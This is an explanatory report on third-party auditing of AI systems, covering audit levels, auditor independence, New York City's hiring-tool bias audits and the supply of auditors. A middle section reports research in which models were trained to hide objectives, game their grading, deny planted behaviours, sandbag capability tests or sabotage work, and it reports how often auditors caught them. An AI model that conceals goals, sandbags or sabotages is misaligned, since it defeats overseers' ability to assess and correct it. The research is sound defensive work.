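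Some assessments had reached AAL-1 by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods, but no audit appears to have claimed that level since. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had non-public material from Anthropic for a review that shares some features of AAL-2. However, METR was judging the argument in one risk report, whereas AAL-2 also covers the company's practices more broadly. If large investments begin soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

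Illinois's audits will probably need something close to AAL-2, because auditors must judge whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and an AAL-1 auditor can't detect a gap between written policy and actual practice. If the estimates are right, such an audit would cost at least $1 million, which is also the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation. The fine alone therefore gives a developer little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit.

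The top level, AAL-4, is the most relevant to audits across borders. Brundage and colleagues designed it partly for tasks such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims. They expect an AAL-4 audit may require auditors from several jurisdictions and government security clearances.

### Can developers give access without leaking secrets?

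The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". Its members have good reason to be careful about access, because competitors could benefit from a leaked model and criminals could run it without its safeguards.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk of leaks. An auditor can write a test program, try it on a mock version of the model and then submit it to run on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there. The developer has to be careful about which results it returns, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some of them. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. Confidentiality contracts add a legal deterrent.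 Casper and colleagues also note that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly recruit them.

Evaluators have adopted some of these precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Secure computing is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small models not in commercial use.

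The developer shouldn't see the auditor's tests because it could then train its model to pass them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. For example, a developer that wouldn't release its bias-test logs couldn't expect a clean opinion on its bias testing.

Even with secure rooms and contracts, export controls may prevent foreign nationals, including auditors, from seeing some of the information. A European regulator could then have to rely on an American auditor's account of evidence that its own staff can't inspect.

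### How a developer can influence its auditor

Desai criticises the White House accord for leaving open who counts as an outside auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Suppose a firm helps a developer design its safety controls, then audits them within a narrow scope agreed with the developer and reports no problems. Even if the report is accurate, a customer could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord's commitments plainly leave these questions open.

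Payment can affect an auditor's judgement even if nobody asks for a favourable result, because the firm may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that could easily come to depend financially on the companies they assess. Donations don't remove the problem entirely. Donors fund METR, but AI companies give it free access to their models, and a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model.

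Some evaluators publish unwelcome conclusions. METR concluded in its review that the Anthropic report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied too heavily on a survey with problems such as its sample size. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has also released reports on unreleased models independently of their developers. These cases show that an evaluator with privileged access can criticise a developer in public, but not how often evaluators soften or drop a criticism.

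Deeper access may bring auditors too close to the company they audit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who have desks at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

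The company might also control what the public reads. Amodei proposed that Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter in practice. A serious weakness in a model's defences, for instance, would be bad publicity, but there would also be a real security reason to keep it secret.

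### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these conflicts comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with Gujarat's pollution regulator. The state already required each heavily polluting plant to choose and pay a private firm to audit it every year. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the usual system.

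Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a mixture of fine dust and soot, when 59% actually did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

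A made-up example shows why the new rules might work. Suppose a false report is worth $50,000 to an auditor in future business, and inspectors recheck one report in five. The auditor keeps the $50,000 four times out of five, so the penalty for getting caught would have to exceed $200,000 for lying to lose money on average. Random assignment reduces the gain from lying. If the plant can't rehire the auditor, the false report is worth little, and even a small penalty may be enough. The trial changed all of these things together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

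AI developers also choose and pay their auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest. Rechecking an AI audit is harder than measuring the same chimney again, because a model's replies vary and a second red team might honestly get a different result. Rechecks would therefore need large samples and a written rule for how much disagreement is suspicious. A finding that managers take safety seriously is even harder to recheck, because no instrument can measure it.

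Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors who can do the same job. Such a pool is plausible for bias tests of hiring tools, where there are many products and the calculation is simple. It is harder to find for frontier models, which only a few companies make and few specialists can audit. Once auditors in Gujarat reported honestly, plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator could close them down. Most AI developers face no comparable threat, so more honest auditing might not change their behaviour as much.

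### Registration, disclosure or a clearinghouse

Registration is the mildest remedy. California's registry will let the state remove auditors that break its independence rules, which makes misconduct riskier for auditors. Developers have little to fear from it, because auditors, rather than developers, submit their details to the state. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to please the client.

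Disclosing conflicts of interest also takes little effort and exposes few secrets. Desai wants assessors to declare relevant commercial relationships before they start work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, has gone further with AEF-1, a standard with a checklist of possible conflicts. AEF-1 has strict rules on equity and bars the developer from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard still has large gaps. The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

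Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. It seems to have disclosed the job talks itself, which the question did not require. Bak-Coleman also notes that OpenAI chose Goodfire, an AI research company, as an embedded assessor in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Asking about the previous few years and about job talks would be an easy improvement, but readers would still have to guess how much a disclosed conflict affected the result.

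Other proposals set conditions for the work itself. CDT warns that badly designed assessments could ignore the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. An auditor with no conflicts at all could still produce such an assessment if the scope were wrong. Miranda Bogen, one of the article's authors, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in a personal capacity, along with more than 100 others. The letter calls for:

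- independent evaluators with full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings;
- several evaluation organisations at each company, with different expertise;
- openness about methods, access and results;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

The last condition will worry developers most. The letter makes exceptions for customers' data, and lets companies redact findings to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Amodei offered fairly similar terms, but the letter would limit redactions to a fixed period. Hosting several teams would also cost more and bring more people close to confidential information, although each team could see only what its part of the work required.

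The strongest remedy would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would oversee and accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign the auditors. This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat reform. But the fee is opt-in, whereas the law required the plants in Gujarat to be audited, so the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to join. Illinois could fix this for its developers by requiring them to use an auditor assigned by the clearinghouse, but its current law lets them choose.

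Developers would reasonably object to giving an outside auditor access to their secrets, particularly one who had just audited a competitor. A clearinghouse could address some of these objections by vetting auditors for security, keeping separate teams for rival companies, and letting a developer reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest. Cost is a more serious problem for small firms. An audit at AVERI's lowest level would cost at least 6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $5 million, but less than 0.2% for one with $500 million. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would spread the cost, provided that the large companies opted in.

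## Do audits catch real problems?

Audits do catch real problems, but nobody knows what share they miss. An audit helps only if it takes place, finds the fault and leads someone to fix it. In New York City, which has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. In experiments where researchers hid faults in AI models, one auditor classified all five models correctly and another team classified one out of five correctly. Three companies sharply cut the error rates of their face-analysis software after a public audit named them, which is the clearest sign that audits lead to repairs.

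### How New York measures bias in hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation.

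The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios separately for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, each time comparing groups with the most selected group. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the earlier hiring-tool example were all either Black or white, with 500 people in each combination of race and sex.

| Group | Selected out of 500 | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
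|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 210 | 42% | 1.00 |
| White men | 190 | 38% | 0.90 |
| White women | 190 | 38% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 150 | 30% | 0.71 |

The ratio is 0.85 for women overall and 0.95 for Black applicants overall, so both pass the four-fifths rule. Only a calculation that combines race and sex shows that the tool picks Black women at less than three-quarters of the rate for Black men.

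Combined groups can be very small, which makes their ratios unstable. In the city's own worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules therefore let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids alarming figures based on a handful of people, but bias against the smallest groups may never appear in an audit.

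The same worked example contains a mistake. In its table by race, the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for a ratio of 0.97. In its table by race and sex, the rows for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because the first table has 13 more applicants but 32 more selections. The example is fictional, but an auditor could easily make the same mistake in a real report.

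Many tools score candidates instead of choosing between them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the rate of men. An audit that followed the rules correctly would not show this disparity.

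Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking the laws against discrimination.

### Few employers publish an audit

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found that 18 employers, or about 5%, had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to candidates (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

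These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only when an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same tool and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders can't see how it made the decision. Eighteen audits would be an excellent result if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but a terrible one if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply.

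Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine for not publishing an audit comes to $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a low ratio could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. The published results are therefore probably better than those for hiring tools in general.

Employers also seem to repeat audits inconsistently from year to year. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. They found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some employers had posted the new report at the old one's web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless someone had saved a copy.

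### The city found one problem and the state found 17

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

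The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline with questions about automated hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, writing for the consulting firm DCI in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. DCI performs these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but that interest does not easily explain the results of the test calls. Because most of the calls never reached the department, the small number of complaints is very weak evidence that employers are complying.

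The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on whether those 17 are genuine. DLA Piper reports that the department's staff hadn't used their own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

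All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison therefore shows how well the department read existing audits, but not how many employers should have published one and didn't.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, analysed 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

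That can be consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of the published ratios were above 0.8, because an audit contains many ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being low, an audit with 20 of them would have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. The two studies also used different samples. Bias audits do find disparities that deserve a closer look, although a low ratio for a small group may be due to chance.

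Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Several audits left out far more people than they included. Even a modest amount of missing data can have a large effect. Suppose our hiring tool also assessed 200 women whose sex the auditor didn't know. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would fall from 34% to 28%, and the impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.71. If it selected them all, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

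Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of range for the audits that disclosed how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, but this is unlikely because it assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

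An auditor can also test a tool on the wrong data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there aren't enough records. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so even a very biased tool would get a good result.

Real records can also mislead, because the rules let several employers pool their data. An employer that interviews everyone in the top half of the scores and another that interviews only the top 5% can post the same pooled audit. A job applicant reading it can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer they are applying to.

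Companies made broad claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result "clear" in green.

### Searching for faults that researchers planted

An ordinary audit can't show what the auditor missed, because nobody has a complete list of the system's faults. To address this, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

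In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the researchers trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in its grading, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found this hidden objective. That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and participants can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

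AI agents can repeat an audit many times because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes a test in which AI agents investigated a model with a hidden objective. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success, and an outside auditor with only chat access can't use them. The researchers had also developed their agent on this same test, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

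AuditBench tests the same idea on a larger scale. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. An AI agent questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

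At least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. This scoring is generous, because a developer given ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was true.

The best tools in AuditBench used a second AI model to generate a large variety of prompts, and didn't look inside the model being tested. Some tools for reading the model's internals helped with the easier models, but on average they made the agent slightly less successful with the models trained most strongly against confessing. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier result and with the case for white-box access. Part of the explanation is that agents used some tools badly or followed false leads. The best tools also needed more access than a customer has, because they made the model continue raw text or begin its reply with words the tester had chosen,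 which ordinary chat products don't usually allow. An auditor negotiating access should therefore ask for these controls as well as the weights.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across the tools, it succeeded in an average of 51% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest type. Nobody knows which type most resembles a future frontier model with a fault its developer didn't intend.

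### Auditors also raise false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* for this reason. A sandbagging model hides what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked a team of three or four auditors to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging.

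In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, whose odd but harmless behavior had looked suspicious. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got only two of the five right, fewer than the 2.5 they would get on average by tossing a coin for each model.

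The game was hard to win because a second team had built the models specifically to fool the auditors, so it resembled auditing a dishonest developer more than finding an accidental fault. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the auditors were mostly wrong even though they could look inside the models, so deeper access does not guarantee a reliable audit.

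The researchers restored every sandbagging model's full ability by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The finding is therefore more useful to developers than to auditors, because developers could use this training before a dangerous-capability test without first finding out whether the model was sandbagging.

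A month later, Anthropic reported a successful audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly identified all five within two hours. The task was much easier than the sandbagging game because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The auditor was also an Anthropic employee who had full access and used the company's own methods.

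The AI agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit and usually marked the incriminating ones correctly, but lost that evidence when it summarised them. The human caught the other two saboteurs by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts. An audit report that gives only average scores could hide even blatant sabotage. If ten of the 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for bad behaviour and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.04, which nobody would notice.

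In real organisations, auditors do find faults that nobody planted as a test. The ICO found unreliable bias tests at several makers of hiring tools, and METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. But no one knows what fraction of those companies' faults the reviewers found.

### Does anyone fix what an audit finds?

Diakopoulos argues that audits only produce information that others have to use, and don't guarantee accountability. New York's experience supports this. Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why complaints are so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.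 The department cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but few test calls had reached it, so it was unlikely to have such evidence.

Enforcement may be changing. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The department has the resources to reopen the Comptroller's 17 cases.

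A much older example shows that publicity can work without a regulator. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* audit tested commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++, whose products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit hadn't named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

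| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released improved versions. The auditors needed only the access any customer could buy and had no power to penalise anyone.

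The two unnamed companies strengthen the case, but they aren't a proper control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so their products might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The researchers also hadn't chosen at random which companies to name. The named companies knew what kind of test they had failed, so their products may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. Even so, it is hard to believe that all three would have made such large gains in about a year if nobody had published the results.

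Publishing error rates probably worked because the fault was easy to understand, the companies could fix it with better training data, and competitors' scores appeared side by side. A finding that a frontier developer's internal controls have a "material deviation" has none of these advantages. Readers would struggle to judge how serious it was or whether a rival would have done better.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the report must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to say in writing how it will carry them out, or to justify not doing so and describe what it will do instead. This makes a critical report harder to ignore, and the next year's auditor can check whether the company made the changes it promised.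 But the company writes the response itself, and a promise to improve how its recommendation algorithm handles harmful videos might lead to a new policy document without changing what users see.

The pollution audits in Gujarat remain the strongest evidence that better audits can change behaviour, because the researchers measured the pollution itself. Researchers could do the equivalent for AI systems by measuring a hiring tool's selection rates before and after an audit, or by repeating the attacks that had succeeded against a chatbot.

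### When an audit gives false assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none, because customers may stop asking questions. The most prominent recent allegations of bad audits concern Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for security standards. They involve SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, which cover information security rather than AI specifically, but many AI companies use the same kinds of report to reassure customers.

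In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company Delve hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures its clients had never put in place. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, summarised the main accusations, which were that Delve had fabricated evidence for certificates and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. IANS treated these claims as unproven, but noted that if the certificates are flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them.

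Some of the allegations rest on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports that is said to have found conclusions written in advance. It also says some of Delve's packages cost $6,000 to $15,000, well below what traditional auditors charge. A low price isn't evidence of fraud, since software can make paperwork cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the testing behind a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

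If the allegations are true, a customer would have found it very hard to detect the problem from a single report, because conclusions written before the evidence arrived look like any others until someone compares hundreds of reports. Gerchick and colleagues noticed something similar in New York, where different employers had posted audits with identical numbers. That may have been legitimate, since the rules allow pooled data, but the researchers could question it only because they had collected all the reports. They recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to a central public archive. An archive would also help regulators spot an auditor who never finds anything wrong.

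### What evidence is missing

The biggest gap in the evidence is the detection rate, the share of faulty models that audits catch. Without it, nobody can tell how much a clean report lowers the risk that a model is faulty. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and auditors never flag a sound model. If auditors catch 35 of the 100 faulty models, 965 models get a clean report and 65 of those are faulty, so a clean report lowers the risk only from 10% to 6.7%. If they catch 90, it lowers the risk to 1.1%, but the buyer reads the same report in both cases.

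AuditBench's success rates can't fill this gap. Its faults are artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. Its auditor was a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger agent or an experienced person might do better. Regulators could still use the method by giving every firm that wants to audit frontier models a few test models, some with planted faults and some harmless, and publishing how many each firm classified correctly. The test models would have to change often, or firms would learn to recognise them.

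Control groups are also rare. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Nobody recorded how the city's hiring tools treated applicants before the law, and researchers have no comparable set of tools that the law didn't cover. A legislature could create a comparison cheaply by phasing in an audit requirement and randomly choosing which companies go first. That would work for hiring tools because thousands of employers use them, but too few companies build frontier models for it to work there.

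The third gap is the lack of published failures. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed. Perhaps no tool deserved to fail, or perhaps clients kept bad results private. Requiring auditors to report the number of passes and failures each year, without naming clients, would help show which explanation is right and would reveal no trade secrets.

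Even a well-tested auditor would miss some harms. Diakopoulos notes that certain effects of AI become visible only over a long period, so an audit that takes a few weeks is poorly suited to detecting them. For example, a hiring tool could pass every yearly test and still change who chooses to apply.

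## Are there enough qualified auditors?

There are probably enough people to audit ordinary AI systems such as hiring tools, but not enough to audit the companies that build the most capable models. By a rough estimate, 10,000 audits of ordinary systems a year would need about 1,300 full-time auditors, and the UK alone employs about 12,500 people in AI assurance. The lack of settled criteria probably slows these audits more than staff shortages do. Auditing eight frontier developers would take only about 50 specialists, but few people have the skills, and the developers control auditors' access and compete to hire the same people.

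### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor of the hiring tool has to measure bias and know how many applications are needed for a reliable result. The auditor also needs to understand security, because an applicant might hide instructions to the model in a CV. Other requirements are knowledge of discrimination law, which determines which groups to compare, and enough knowledge of recruitment to see how recruiters use the tool's rankings. The auditor also needs training in audit method, such as how to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and word a conclusion that others can rely on.

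Few firms have all the skills needed to audit AI systems. Brown observes that the firms best placed to test these systems often have little training in assurance, and vice versa. In the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, the big accounting firms could check the platforms' procedures, but the field wasn't ready to judge how the algorithms behaved.

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. That is too strict for routine checks, since an auditor can confirm that a test took place before release without being able to design one. The rule fits better when the auditor has to judge how good the test was.

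### ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, sets rules for the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. A checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces many of them. Each auditor must have:

- university-level education or equivalent training;
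- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- supervised experience from the past five years, amounting to ten audit days or three management-system audits.

A team leader must also have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Hardly anyone had done that many when the standard was new, so information-security audits can count instead until the end of 2027. Every auditor must understand AI and auditing, but only the team as a whole needs the more technical knowledge, such as how to assess bias.

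These rules require a lot of experience, but none of it has to be in testing models. Someone could qualify with four years in IT support, a year helping a bank install a chatbot, the course and the supervised audits. That person could check whether a company followed its own risk procedure, but probably couldn't devise the attack that makes the furniture shop's agent leak an address.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier short of auditors can't outsource an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to a specialist testing firm, although it can contract individual experts. It also can't advise its certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. An expert who has advised a company on its management system normally has to wait two years before helping to certify it. These rules protect independence, but they also shrink the already small pool of available auditors.

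The equivalent standard for information-security auditors also used to require four years of experience, but now requires only "sufficient" experience. Certifiers can therefore hire people sooner, but have to decide what is sufficient. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, published someone's question about whether six months would be enough.

### How many auditors are there?

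Nobody keeps a count of qualified AI auditors, so the available figures give only an indirect picture.

| Group | Latest figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 | At least five | Vendors' own announcements |
| Certifiers seeking UK accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | 19 in September 2025 | UK accreditation body |
| Notified bodies designated under the EU's AI Act | Probably none or very few | Inferred from a trade association's timetable |
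| Organisations that can assess frontier models | Perhaps ten | Rough estimate |
| UK firms in AI assurance | 524 in 2024 | UK government |
| People employed in UK AI assurance | About 12,500 | UK government estimate, reported by a vendor |

The five certifiers are BSI (2026), DQS (2026), LRQA, Perry Johnson Registrars and ControlCase. BSI holds accreditations from three countries, so adding up national lists would count some firms more than once. In September 2025, the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more in progress, which suggests a worldwide total of a few dozen by now. It is harder to tell how much work they do. CertBetter's *Top 10 ISO Certification Bodies in UK*, a vendor's guide, reports that the main international database of certificates closed on 1 January 2026.

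The number of notified bodies is more worrying because EU law will require some developers to use one. Member states have to set up authorities before they can designate these bodies. By June 2026, nine of the 27 states had named both types of authority that the AI Act requires, 12 had done so in part and six had named none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law only in July. The association of TÜV testing companies, whose members want this work, then called for fast designation, as Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports.

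Team-NB, which represents the notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation might not begin until early 2027. The designation rules of the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, took effect on 11 June 2026, but no country had designated a body by 8 September, according to the online guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

As a stopgap, the EU allows notified bodies that already assess products to assess the AI in them too, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's rules for these products apply, so the bodies will need a designation under the Act to continue. There is no similar arrangement for face recognition software, whose makers may need a notified body by December 2027, less than a year after designation might begin.

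METR, SecureBio, Transluce and FAR.AI have published tests or reviews of frontier models, but each specialises in part of the work. Regulators need people with the same skills. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff just before it gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to a Czech news item, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

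The UK's assurance market looks much larger, but third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the government's technology department, DSIT, put the market at more than 524 companies, which added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector?*, a summary of the roadmap by the vendor ISMS.online, gives a figure of 12,500 employees. The size of the market gives little indication of how many of these companies could audit a model.

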